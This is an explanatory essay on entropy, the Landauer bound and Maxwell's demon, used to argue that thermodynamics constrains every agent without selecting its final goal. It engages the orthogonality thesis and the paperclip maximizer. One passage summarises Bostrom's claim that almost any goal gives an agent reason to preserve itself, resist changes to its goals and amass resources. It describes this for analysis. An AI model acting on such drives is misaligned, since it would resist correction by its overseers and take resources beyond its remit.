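# Why the second law of thermodynamics constrains every agent but selects no final goal

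## What do the second law and the idea of a final goal say?

The second law of thermodynamics gives natural processes a direction. Heat flows from a hot body to a cold one and does not flow back unaided. A dropped cup breaks, and the pieces do not jump back onto the table. The first law, conservation of energy, would allow both processes to run in reverse. Sadi Carnot discovered the principle behind the second law in 1824 while working out how much work a steam engine can draw from heat. Rudolf Clausius formulated the law in 1850, and in 1865 he named the quantity it governs entropy. Physicists know of no process that destroys entropy, and the law applies to brains and computers as fully as to steam engines.

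Philosophers of artificial intelligence ask what a very intelligent agent would want. Some writers have tried to answer this question from physics, reasoning that if the universe has a direction, sufficiently advanced minds will end up pursuing the same thing. Judging that argument requires a fairly exact understanding of both the second law and what it is to have a goal.

### Entropy

Toss four coins. Anyone who looks at each coin in turn can tell sixteen results apart, but someone who hears only the number of heads cannot. "No heads" fits one arrangement, "one head" fits four, "two heads" fits six, and then the numbers fall again to four and one. Physicists call the full description (which coin shows what) a microstate and the coarse description (how many heads) a macrostate. Entropy measures how many microstates fit a given macrostate:

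S = k ln W

Here W is the number of microstates, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which gives entropy its units of heat divided by temperature. Four heads give W = 1 and so S = 0, and two heads give W = 6 and S = 1.79k. With a hundred coins, "all heads" fits one arrangement, while "fifty heads" fits about 10²⁹. The logarithm makes entropies add, because two separate boxes with W₁ and W₂ arrangements have W₁ × W₂ between them, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The formula appears on Ludwig Boltzmann's grave in Vienna, although, as *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) points out, Boltzmann never wrote it in that form.

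In a gas, the microstate is the position and momentum of every particle. To define the macrostate, Lebowitz (2021), in *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, divides the box into many cells and records, within some tolerance, the number of particles in each cell and their total momentum and energy. A finer record would match fewer microstates, so the entropy depends partly on which large-scale quantities one chooses to track. Since each particle can be in either the left or right half of the box, Lebowitz puts the ratio of microstates with all N particles on the left to those with an even spread at about 2⁻ᴺ. For 10²⁰ particles, roughly the smallest number he counts as macroscopic, that ratio has about 3 × 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

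### The law as an inequality

An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything outside it. For such a system the second law is

ΔS ≥ 0

where ΔS is the entropy at the end minus the entropy at the start. Equality holds for an idealised reversible process; every real process adds something.

The standard illustration, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), is a gas held in the left half of a container by a dividing wall. When the wall is removed, the gas spreads to fill the container. Each particle now has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ and S increases by Nk ln 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin for one mole of gas (6.02 × 10²³ particles). Clausius observed, in an example that *Microcanonical Thermostatistics as Foundation of Thermodynamics* retells, that if the container is insulated and the gas is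 ideal, the gas keeps its energy and temperature and does no work. No force pulls the gas toward disorder; it spreads because its particles move around and nearly all the arrangements open to them are spread-out ones.

The second law is statistical. *Absorbing the Arrow of Electromagnetic Radiation* (2022) states that the entropy of a closed system "will almost always either increase or remain the same". Exceptions become rarer as the number of particles grows. Two particles bouncing around a box are both in the left half a quarter of the time, and a film of them looks equally plausible forwards and backwards. *Statistical Mechanics*, a review of the subject's foundations, uses two hard spheres as its example of a system with no visible arrow of time. Ten particles are all in the left half in about one observation in a thousand, and a hundred particles in about one in 10³⁰. Lebowitz reports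 that for a macroscopic system, the fraction of microstates from which entropy would noticeably fall over any period up to the age of the universe shrinks exponentially with the number of atoms.

Two nineteenth-century objections still shape how physicists state the counting argument. Josef Loschmidt pointed out in 1876 that the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so for every gas that spreads there is a possible gas that contracts. In 1896 Ernst Zermelo used a theorem of Henri Poincaré's to add that a gas in a box must at some point return arbitrarily close to its starting state. Both are right about the mechanics, but the counting argument still holds because the contracting states are a vanishing share of the total and the return would take too long for anyone to see. Without further information, the same counting would imply that entropy was higher in the past too, so physicists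 also assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. When asked what the beginning of the universe has to do with a sugar cube dissolving in tea, Lebowitz answered that the only connection is indirect, in that the tea, the sugar and the person asking all exist because of that beginning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival approaches to explaining why the second law holds, with no agreed framework among philosophers of physics. The dispute about goals does not depend on which approach is correct, because it uses only the inequality that the law states.

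### Free energy, refrigerators and plants

Few things of interest are isolated. A factory, an animal or a computer exchanges heat with its surroundings. Physicists call the surroundings a heat bath when they are so large that they absorb heat without changing temperature. A bath at temperature T that takes in heat Q gains entropy Q/T. The bath and the thing inside it form an isolated system, so the second law applies to the pair.

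A useful quantity drops out of this. Suppose a system in a bath takes in heat Q and does an amount of work A, so that its own energy U changes by Q − A. The bath has lost entropy Q/T. For the total not to fall, the system's entropy must rise by at least Q/T, which means that Q can be at most TΔS. Put that limit into the energy balance and the work obeys

A ≤ −ΔF, with F = U − TS

F is the free energy, the part of a system's energy that can become work at the temperature of the surroundings. To do work, a system has to lower its free energy, and the work it does can't exceed the drop in F.

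The gas in the box shows the difference between energy and free energy. If the gas slowly pushes a piston until its volume doubles, in a bath at 300 kelvin (27 °C), *Entropy and perpetual computers* gives the work it does as NkT ln 2, which is about 1,730 joules for one mole. The gas's own energy does not change. The bath supplies the heat, and the rise in the gas's entropy allows that heat to become work. If someone pulls out the wall instead, the gas ends in the same state but does no work. The total energy is still the same, but 1,730 joules of free energy have been lost and the total entropy has risen by 5.76 joules per kelvin. Physicists call such a net gain, summed over the system and its surroundings, entropy production. The difference between energy and free energy also explains why a ship can't use a warm sea at its own temperature as fuel, even though the sea holds an enormous amount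 of energy.

A refrigerator obeys the second law, though people sometimes think it is an exception. It uses free energy from electricity to lower the entropy of the food inside, and it raises the entropy of the kitchen by more. Suppose it draws 1,000 joules of heat out of food at 275 kelvin and releases heat into a kitchen at 295 kelvin. The food loses 1,000/275, or 3.64, joules per kelvin of entropy. The kitchen must gain at least that much, which requires at least 1,073 joules of heat, so the motor must supply at least 73 joules. If the motor uses 300 joules, the kitchen receives 1,300 joules of heat and gains 4.41 joules per kelvin of entropy, so total entropy rises by 0.77 joules per kelvin.

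A growing plant also uses sunlight to make an orderly thing out of less orderly material. Light from the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 kelvin, brings in very roughly 0.2 joules per kelvin of entropy with every 1,000 joules of energy. When the same energy leaves the plant as heat at 300 kelvin, it carries off about 3.3 joules per kelvin. The plant can build leaves and wood as long as the entropy it loses by building them does not exceed the difference between these two amounts. The second law also applies to computation, where erasing a single bit of memory releases at least a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer bound.

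### Agents and what they want

An agent here means anything that steers outcomes toward those that rank high on some scale. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, describes an agent as looking for courses of action whose results score well on a function that rates outcomes. An agent need not be conscious or have feelings, and the scale can rank anything.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) relies throughout on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. If a woman learns Italian to sing opera, and sings opera because she loves it, singing is her final goal and learning Italian is an instrumental one. She might well drop the Italian if she lost her voice. *Bostrom on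 superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, describes final goals as the agent's reason for being, with everything else it does tailored to them.

The standard example of an alien final goal is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined, highly intelligent agent whose only final goal is for there to be more paperclips. Bostrom lists it beside two others, a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. The example is deliberately silly, so that nobody will think intelligence by itself leads to such a goal. Yudkowsky describes the paperclip maximizer as working out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would produce a great many, which are both questions of fact.

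Bostrom argues that almost any final goal, including maximizing paperclips, gives an agent reason to stay in existence, keep its goals from being altered, improve its thinking and technology, and gather resources. He counts free energy among the resources that, with mature technology, "could be processed to serve almost any goal". Even an agent that wanted exactly thirty-two paperclips might keep acquiring resources without limit, if doing so had no drawback, to check repeatedly that it had made thirty-two. These shared aims are instrumental, so two agents may compete for the same sunlight but want it for entirely different ends.

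Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals are independent dimensions along which possible agents can differ, so more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether rationality involves more than that skill, so someone who thinks a fully rational being would see that paperclips are worthless need not disagree with him. He also admits exceptions. A very simple mind may not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The orthogonality thesis also doesn't predict what engineers will build. Yudkowsky treats it as a claim that intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible, and he separates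 a weak form of it from a stronger one about how hard such agents are to make.

Bostrom wrote of logically possible agents, so one could object that physics rules out some agents that logic allows. *Arguing orthogonality published form* addresses this objection by defending a narrower claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist in this universe.

### The inference in dispute

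The best-known appeal to thermodynamics comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological growth. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), two of its pseudonymous founders, set out its physical basis in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They trace life to dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that driven matter tends, under some conditions, toward arrangements with a history of absorbing and dissipating work. On this basis, they describe a movement that aims to follow the "will of the universe". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* sums up the underlying idea as a simple principle of thermodynamics that favours the spread of ever more complex, intelligent and productive life.

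*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition. It argues that a genius devoted to making paperclips may exist somewhere in the space of possible minds, but that this does not show that realistic training, selection and self-modification would produce one. If these processes have a final destination, the paper says, it is "neither human morality nor paperclips, but intelligence optimization itself".

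These texts differ in their physics and in the final goal they propose, but they can be reduced to the same short argument from the second law. The premises are that all agents are physical systems and that physics has a direction, since total entropy does not fall. The conclusion is that agents that become intelligent enough will come to share a final goal, whether that is to produce entropy, to capture free energy or to become even more intelligent.

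Opponents accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because the second law limits how much free energy every agent can use without determining what the agent uses it for.

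## How much heat must a computation give off?

An agent has to compute to choose between plans, and the silicon or neurons it computes with are a physical system in a heat bath. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, tried to work out the least power a computer needs and arrived at a lower limit on the heat released by erasing a bit, now called the Landauer bound. The bound doesn't imply that every step of a computation must release some minimum amount of heat, though many people have believed this, both before Landauer and since. The difference affects what the bound can tell us about intelligent agents.

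### Erasing one bit

A memory can consist of a single particle in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them, which physicists call a double well. The memory holds a 0 when the particle is in the left valley and a 1 when it is in the right. The molecules of the heat bath constantly jostle the particle with energies of around kT, so the hill must be several times higher than kT for the memory to last.

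Suppose nobody knows what the bit is, and each valley is equally likely. Two arrangements fit that description, so W = 2 and the memory has entropy k ln 2. Now someone resets the bit to 0 without looking at it, which means that the same procedure has to work from either valley. One procedure that does so is to lower the hill, tilt the landscape to the left until the particle drifts into the left valley, raise the hill again and take away the tilt. Only one arrangement now fits, so W = 1, and the memory's entropy has changed by

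ΔS = k ln 1 − k ln 2 = −k ln 2

Total entropy can't fall, so the bath's gain, Q/T, must be at least k ln 2, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin the bound is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The heat comes from the work done to tilt the landscape. The physics is the same as for the gas in the box, but with a single molecule and in reverse. Pressing the molecule into half of the box takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which leaves as heat.

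A reset that sometimes fails can cost less. If the particle ends in the left valley with probability p, the memory keeps some of its entropy and the bound becomes

Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

When the reset always works (p = 1), the minimum heat is the full Landauer bound, kT ln 2. The minimum is zero at p = ½, because the reset then leaves the bit as random as it was. It falls steeply between these two cases, so a reset that works 80% of the time has a minimum of 0.19kT, less than a third of the full bound.

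The bound applies to the average over many erasures. In a model of a particle in a double well, Dillenschneider and Lutz (2008), in *Memory erasure in small systems*, found that a single complete erasure can release less than kT ln 2, because the heat varies from run to run. Sometimes the bath's molecules happen to push the particle the right way. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that a machine could also export entropy by scrambling some feature of its surroundings other than heat, although heat is the usual form.

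### Computing without erasing

The derivation depends on two possible starting states ending up as one. Such an operation is logically irreversible, because its output doesn't determine its input. Resetting a bit is logically irreversible. So is the AND operation, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs. The NOT operation swaps 0 and 1, so different inputs always give different outputs, and Landauer's argument sets no minimum heat for it.

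Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, names John von Neumann, Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin among those who thought that every elementary act of information processing, including measuring something or copying a record, must give off about kT of heat. He argues that only destroying information must give off heat. To copy a bit x onto a blank bit y, a machine can perform y := y + x, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. To clear y again, when y is known to equal x, it can perform y := y − x. Because each operation undoes the other, a machine can clear a duplicate without having to give off any minimum amount of heat, but it can't do the same with its only copy.

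In 1973 Bennett turned this into a method for running any computation without erasing anything. The machine computes the answer while keeping all its intermediate results, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards to clear the intermediate results.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose a machine has to check whether four switches, a, b, c and d, are all on. An ordinary machine might keep one working bit and overwrite it each time it checks another switch, and each overwriting can destroy information. A reversible machine can use three blank working bits and one blank bit for the answer:

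1. It adds "a AND b" to the first working bit, "first AND c" to the second, and "second AND d" to the third. The third working bit now holds the answer.
2. It copies the third working bit onto the answer bit.
3. It subtracts "second AND d" from the third working bit, "first AND c" from the second, and "a AND b" from the first.

All three working bits are blank again, the switches are as they were, and the answer is in its place. The machine cleared each bit while it still held the values used to calculate it, so it never needed a blind reset. Resetting the three bits blindly would have released at least 3kT ln 2 of heat. The method takes extra memory and roughly twice as many steps, and it leaves the input in place. Bennett adds that an efficiently programmed reversible version need not use much more time or memory than the original.

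An ordinary computer that overwrites its working bits is more wasteful than the derivation suggests. Erasing a random bit slowly enough raises the bath's entropy by k ln 2 and lowers the memory's by the same amount, so total entropy doesn't change. But the intermediate results of a calculation aren't random, because the input determines them. Resetting such a bit without making use of its value still heats the bath, but the memory has no entropy to lose, so total entropy rises. Bennett compares this to letting a gas expand without extracting any work, then using work to compress it again.

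A low-heat computer must avoid erasure, and its hardware must also carry out each step gently. Running a reversible program on an ordinary laptop would not reduce the heat. Bennett describes machines whose parts drift about in a heat bath while a weak force pushes them forward through the computation. The heat per step is proportional to the force, and the speed is roughly proportional to it, so the heat per step approaches zero as the speed does. His example from nature is the copying of DNA into RNA, a chemical reaction that can run in either direction and goes forward mainly because the cell removes one of the by-products. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed an imaginary computer made of colliding hard balls that would run at constant speed with no dissipation, but it would have to be perfectly isolated from heat and noise.

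Some experimental evidence suggests that reversible steps can give off little heat. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which researchers moved electric charge across a resistor and dissipated much less than kT ln 2 when the transfer erased no information. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports that a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30kT dissipated 0.01kT, about a seventieth of the Landauer bound.

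### Maxwell's demon

If thinking can give off so little heat, an intelligent agent with enough information might seem able to get around the second law. James Clerk Maxwell imagined such an agent, later called Maxwell's demon, which watches the molecules of a gas and works a small door between two chambers. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber warms while the other cools, and an engine could run on the temperature difference.

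Leo Szilard simplified the puzzle in 1929 by reducing the gas to one molecule. The molecule moves around a cylinder in a heat bath. The demon finds out which half it is in, inserts a piston, and attaches a weight on the side where the molecule's pressure will lift it. As the molecule pushes the piston, it draws heat from the bath and can do up to kT ln 2 of work. The demon removes the piston and starts again. Each cycle seems to convert heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids.

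However, the demon must store a bit, "left" or "right", to know where to attach the weight, and that bit remains in its memory at the end of the cycle. Resetting it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which cancels the gain. A demon with a thousand blank bits could put off resetting for a thousand cycles, but it would use up its blank memory much as an engine uses up fuel.

Two philosophers of physics, John Earman and John Norton, proposed a demon that could reset its memory without giving off heat. It has separate routines for "left" and "right", and within each routine it knows what its memory holds, so it can set the bit back to a standard value. Bennett replied that the two routines must rejoin at the instruction that begins the next cycle. Nothing in the demon then records which routine it came from, so two states have merged into one, and the demon must give off heat at that point.

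Researchers have since built a Szilard engine from a single-electron box, two tiny metal islands that an electron can tunnel between, and run it at around 0.1 kelvin. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports that Koski and colleagues extracted nearly kT ln 2 of work per bit of information. Knowledge can be turned into work, up to the amount needed to reset the memory.

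### Testing the bound

No thermometer could detect 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat in a drop of water, so experimenters track a particle's path. From the path and the known forces on the particle, they calculate the work those forces did and the heat the particle passed to the bath. A group in Lyon published the first direct test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full.

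The memory was a glass bead with a radius of one micrometre, suspended in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, which in effect created two wells that could hold the bead. At full laser power the barrier between the wells was more than 8kT high, and the bead would typically take about 3,000 seconds to cross it. To erase the bit, the experimenters reduced the power until the barrier was about 2.2kT high, moved the cell of water so that drag pushed the bead toward the chosen well, and then raised the barrier again. They repeated the procedure a few hundred times for each setting and varied how long the push lasted.

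The average heat fell as the push became longer. Bérut and colleagues extended the trend to infinitely slow erasure and got 0.72kT, against a predicted 0.693kT. Individual measurements were uncertain by about 0.15kT. In some runs the heat was below the bound or even negative, as expected from the theory of fluctuations.

The bead ended up in the chosen well at most about 95% of the time, partly because it could slip back while the hill was rising. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) attributes the failures to the experimenters' limited control over the shape of the wells. An imperfect reset has a lower minimum heat, so the experimenters averaged the heat over the successful runs only and treated the result as an approximation to perfect erasure. Their slowest procedure, with a 40-second push, succeeded only about 80% of the time. Over all its runs, it released 0.26kT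 on average, above the 0.19kT minimum for that success rate.

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) used a double well that existed only in a computer program. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, the computer calculated the force the well would exert at that position, and electrodes applied it. These steps repeated every 10 milliseconds. The program could simulate any landscape, so the experimenters made the hill between the wells 13kT high, and the particle never crossed it by accident. As the erasure cycles were made slower, the work needed for complete erasure approached 0.71kT, with an uncertainty of 0.03kT.

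A control experiment used the same lowering and raising of the hill but left out the tilt, so the particle ended up in either well at random. There were two possible states before and two after. The work came to 0.05kT, again with an uncertainty of 0.03kT. This is the most informative result of the tests because the two procedures were nearly identical, except that the one with the tilt merged two states into one.

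In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016), Hong, Lambson and colleagues used a system much closer to computer hardware than beads in water: magnets less than 100 nanometres across, which store a bit as "up" or "down". One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and another drove the magnets into the chosen one. They tracked the magnetisation by reflecting a laser off a large array of magnets, and calculated the energy loss per magnet from how the magnetisation lagged behind the field. Across all runs, at 300 to 400 kelvin, the loss was 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Five trials at 300 kelvin gave 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 1.45kT.

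Hong and colleagues' result is within two standard deviations of the bound for the full set of runs, as they report, but the five room-temperature trials are slightly more than two standard deviations above it. The team attributes most of the excess to magnets misaligned with the field by about a degree. The experiment shows that a practical kind of memory can come within a factor of about two of the bound, though it is much less precise than the feedback trap experiment.

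*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) tested a generalisation of Landauer's reasoning, an equation for any process in which a system exchanges energy and entropy with its environment, including quantum processes that erase nothing. The experimenters held two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms side by side, close enough for atoms to tunnel between them, and then cut the connection within about two milliseconds. They followed what happened for up to 65 milliseconds by releasing the clouds and photographing the pattern the clouds made as they overlapped. Each photograph destroyed the clouds, so they repeated the experiment many times.

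Aimet and colleagues treated one stretch of the 49-micrometre clouds as the system and the rest as its environment. The terms of the generalised equation changed over time as quantum theory predicts. Most of the change came from growing correlations between the system and its environment, and only a small part came from energy passing into the environment. The result supports the relation between entropy, energy and information, but the experiment did not erase a bit, so it provides no new measurement of kT ln 2.

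### Norton's objection

John Norton has argued for two decades that the Landauer bound lacks a sound proof. Norton (2005) complained that its supporters state it vaguely and misapply statistical mechanics to justify it. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, repeats the charge and sets out several separate difficulties.

One objection is that the argument from information is circular or unsupported. If we assume that the second law governs Maxwell's demon, the demon must fail, and memory and erasure add no new principle. Without that assumption, someone has to give an independent reason why processing information must increase entropy, and Norton says nobody has. Bennett largely concedes this. He calls Landauer's principle a restatement of the second law in a sense, but defends it as a way of showing which step of the demon's operation generates the entropy. His concession doesn't affect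 an argument about agents that already takes the second law as a premise.

Norton also objects to the step that gives a random bit an entropy of k ln 2. A gas molecule that can move between two chambers does wander between them, but a stored bit stays where it is, as a memory must, and a probability of one half describes only somebody's uncertainty about it. Norton denies that such a probability generally corresponds to any thermodynamic entropy. He derives the entropy that erasure must add to the surroundings from the volumes of physical states that the procedure merges. For a memory with two equal wells, his inequality gives k ln 2 whatever the probabilities are, so in this standard example he disagrees only about why the figure is correct.

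*Going Round in Circles* reviews the dispute and defends a proof by James Ladyman and three colleagues. They argue that if a machine could reset an unknown bit while releasing less than kT ln 2 of heat, someone could couple it to a one-molecule engine, and the pair would reliably turn heat into work with no other effect. The second law rules this out, so there is no such machine.

Norton responded that the kinds of process the proof relies on would also allow erasure without giving off heat. One could let the molecule wander, put the partition back, check whether the molecule is on the side that represents 0, and repeat until it is. *Going Round in Circles* answers that something has to record the result of each check to decide whether to stop, and that record is another bit that someone must reset. A genuine reset must also follow the same procedure whatever the input. Someone who knows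 that a box holds a 1 can turn the box round to make it a 0, but that knowledge is a second copy of the information, outside the box. This reply seems right to the extent that the disagreement is about what counts as erasing.

Norton's remaining objection concerns noise, and it would change the size of the costs. A process that runs with almost no driving force is in near-perfect balance, and at the scale of molecules a system in balance wanders backwards as readily as forwards. To make a step likely to finish, its end state must be more probable than its starting state, and this takes entropy:

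ΔS = k ln (W₂/W₁)

Here W₂ is the probability that the step has finished and W₁ the probability that it has slipped back. Odds of 99 to 1 require creating 4.6k of entropy, more than six times k ln 2. For a million-step computation to finish without a slip 99% of the time, each step needs odds of about 10⁸ to 1, which requires 18k per step. On this view every molecular-scale step must create entropy, whether or not it is logically reversible, and von Neumann and Brillouin were closer to the truth than Bennett. Norton allows that a machine can create less entropy by making the whole computation one long, slow drift, but he classes that drift with the free expansion of a gas, which is irreversible.

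*Going Round in Circles* disputes Norton's derivation. The 0.05kT from the feedback trap's control run doesn't settle whether Norton is right, because Jun and colleagues counted only the work done on the particle. They deliberately left out the camera, the computer and the lamp, which dissipated far more. Norton's claim covers everything needed to complete a step, including the apparatus that shapes the wells. If he is right, the minimum heat a computation must give off is higher than Bennett thinks, and it depends on the number of steps and how reliable they have to be.

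### Why real machines run far above the bound

Even on Bennett's view, any working agent gives off some heat when it computes, partly because it has to finish in a limited time. In the bead experiment, a push lasting τ seconds released about 8.15/τ kT more heat than the Landauer bound. A ten-second erasure therefore released around 1.5 kT, and a one-second erasure would have released nearly 9 kT if the trend had continued. The extra heat depends heavily on the hardware. In the feedback trap, the natural unit of time was the time the particle takes to diffuse from one well to the other, about 15 seconds. This time grows with the square of the distance between the wells, so halving the distance would let the same particle work four times as fast for the same heat.

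Noise also causes errors, which an agent has to correct. Correcting an error requires finding out what went wrong, which creates a record the agent must eventually clear. Bennett cites the enzymes that proofread DNA as it is copied, where reducing errors increases dissipation. He admits that most accounts of computing near the bound ignore hardware errors.

Bennett's method clears a computation's intermediate results but keeps the input and the answer. This is a problem for an agent that keeps observing the world. A robot with a camera, for example, takes in new input every second, and most of it soon becomes useless. If the robot's memory is finite, it has to overwrite old observations, and it usually has no second copy that would let it erase them reversibly.

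Actual hardware dissipates far more heat than these reasons require. Jun and colleagues put the lowest energy for an elementary switching operation in 2014 at about 1,000kT, roughly 1,400 times the Landauer bound. They say living things sense their surroundings and make decisions on a scale of 10 to 100kT. *Reversible strain-induced magnetization switching in FeGa nanomagnets* gives about 10⁷kT to write one bit in magnetic memory chips of the mid-2010s, 14 million times the bound. It estimates that a design controlled by mechanical strain could reduce this to around 1,000kT. These figures are about a decade old and exclude most of what surrounds a switch or memory cell in a working computer, such as wiring and cooling.

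David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the size of the gap needs explaining. He told Frankel, in *The Thermodynamic Limits of Intelligence* (2022), that the human brain consumes 20% of the body's calories although evolution has had strong reasons to reduce its energy use, and that chip designers have worked just as hard at the same problem. He infers that other constraints keep real systems away from the bound. A brain must be made of noisy neurons, and an ordinary chip must use a particular transistor technology. Wolpert works in stochastic thermodynamics, a field developed since about 2000 for calculating heat and work in systems arbitrarily far from equilibrium. He wants to use it to find the least energy a computation needs under given constraints, which would be more useful to an engineer than kT ln 2.

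Such constraints concern materials, speed and reliability. None of the formulas includes the computation's purpose. The Landauer bound depends on the temperature and on how many bits the agent erases, and Norton's larger minimum depends on the number of steps and the odds of finishing them. At a given temperature, the minimum heat from erasing a bit is the same whether the bit records a chess position or a stock of paperclips.

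Van Hateren (2014), in *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?*, compares Szilard's demon with an "anti-demon" whose goal is to waste free energy. The usual demon is assumed to want work, so it attaches the weight where the molecule will lift it. The anti-demon attaches it on the other side, so that the weight falls and its energy ends up as heat. Over a full cycle the anti-demon wastes more free energy than the usual demon. But both must store one bit to tell the sides apart, and resetting that bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat in either case. The engine works equally well for both, and van Hateren concludes that a demon's goal must come from somewhere else, such as a designer or natural selection.

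## Does a paperclip maximizer obey the second law as well as any other agent?

The demon and anti-demon that van Hateren compares each handle a single molecule, but the comparison also works for agents big enough to run a factory. Suppose an agent absorbs one megawatt from a source at 5,800 kelvin, the temperature of the Sun's surface, and releases its waste heat into surroundings at 300 kelvin. One megawatt is roughly the midday sunlight on 1,000 square metres of ground. The second law sets the same limit on the work the agent can do with that energy whether it is a paperclip maximizer, a supplier of surgical needles or a machine that calculates digits of pi.

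### The budget

Treat both flows as heat. Each second, the source loses 1,000,000/5,800, or 172, joules per kelvin of entropy. The surroundings must gain at least as much, which at 300 kelvin takes 51.7 kilojoules of heat. The agent can use the rest as work:

W ≤ Q (1 − T₀/T₁) = 1,000 kW × (1 − 300/5,800) = 948 kW

Q is the heat absorbed each second, T₁ is the temperature of the source and T₀ is that of the surroundings. Sunlight carries about a third more entropy per joule than ordinary heat from a body at the same temperature, so an agent powered by sunlight would get at most about 930 kilowatts. This section uses the simpler figure, which treats sunlight as ordinary heat.

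If the agent eventually dissipates all this work, the whole megawatt leaves as heat at 300 kelvin. The entropy of the surroundings then rises by 3,333 watts per kelvin, while that of the source falls by 172 watts per kelvin, so the net entropy production is about 3,160 watts per kelvin.

An agent can also store free energy in the things it makes. Combining the conservation of energy with the entropy balance gives an equation that covers every case:

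948 kW = free energy stored per second + T₀ × entropy produced per second

Entropy production can't be negative, so the agent can't store free energy at more than 948 kilowatts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which proposes measuring intelligence against its energy use, starts from the same condition on entropy production.

### Three ways to spend it

Iron ore is mostly iron oxide. Splitting a mole of the common oxide, Fe₂O₃, into metal and oxygen takes about 742 kilojoules of free energy, according to standard thermochemical tables. A mole of the oxide contains 112 grams of iron, so each gram of iron takes at least 6.6 kilojoules. If a paperclip weighs one gram, the agent can make at most about 140 a second, or more than four billion a year. Bending the wire takes only about a joule per clip.

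An agent that wants surgical needles could make them from plain steel with the same minimum energy per gram as paperclips. Stainless steel needs slightly more, because chromium binds oxygen more tightly than iron does. For a steel with 18% chromium and 8% nickel, the same tables give a minimum of about 7.0 kilojoules per gram, so the same megawatt could produce at most about 143 grams a second. The needles' shape adds almost nothing to this minimum. A gram of needles half a millimetre thick has a surface of about ten square centimetres, and creating that much new steel surface takes a few millijoules.

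The third agent only computes digits of pi, erasing its intermediate results as it goes. The Landauer bound at 300 kelvin is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so 948 kilowatts allows at most about 3.3 × 10²⁶ bit erasures a second. A reversible design could do more calculation steps per erasure.

The table gives the ideal case for each agent, with no losses along the way.

| What the agent does | Most it can do each second | Free energy stored | Entropy produced at once | Entropy produced once the products have decayed |
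|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips | about 140 grams | 948 kW | 0 | 3,160 W/K |
| Makes stainless steel needles | about 135 grams | 948 kW | 0 | 3,160 W/K |
| Computes | about 3.3 × 10²⁶ erasures | 0 | 3,160 W/K | 3,160 W/K |

The computing agent turns its whole allowance into heat immediately. The manufacturers put theirs into metal, which holds it until the metal turns back into oxide. An agent's activities therefore affect when it produces entropy, and a paperclip maximizer would presumably keep its clips dry to delay rusting. But this difference between erasing bits and making metal doesn't distinguish paperclips from needles, and an agent could make either for any number of final goals.

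A real factory would also have to find ore, run its furnaces and plan ahead on the same 948 kilowatts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* suggests that an agent running in a repeating cycle has to divide a fixed amount of dissipation between learning about its environment and controlling it. The paper presents this as a rough yardstick that depends on simplifying assumptions. A paperclip maximizer would face the same tradeoff as a needle maker.

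### How much of the entropy concerns the goal?

Entropy hardly differs between a paperclip and an equal mass of scrap, even though it counts arrangements. Standard tables give iron at room temperature an entropy of about 0.49 joules per kelvin per gram. Dividing by k ln 2 gives about 5 × 10²² bits for a one-gram clip, which is how much further information someone would need to know its exact microstate. Nearly all of that entropy comes from the atoms vibrating about their places in the metal.

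Very little of this information could matter to a paperclip maximizer. Suppose it cares where each clip lies along a kilometre-long line, to one part in 10¹⁸, or about the width of a proton. Specifying that position takes log₂ 10¹⁸ ≈ 60 bits. Heating the clip by 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ kelvin would raise its entropy by about the same amount.

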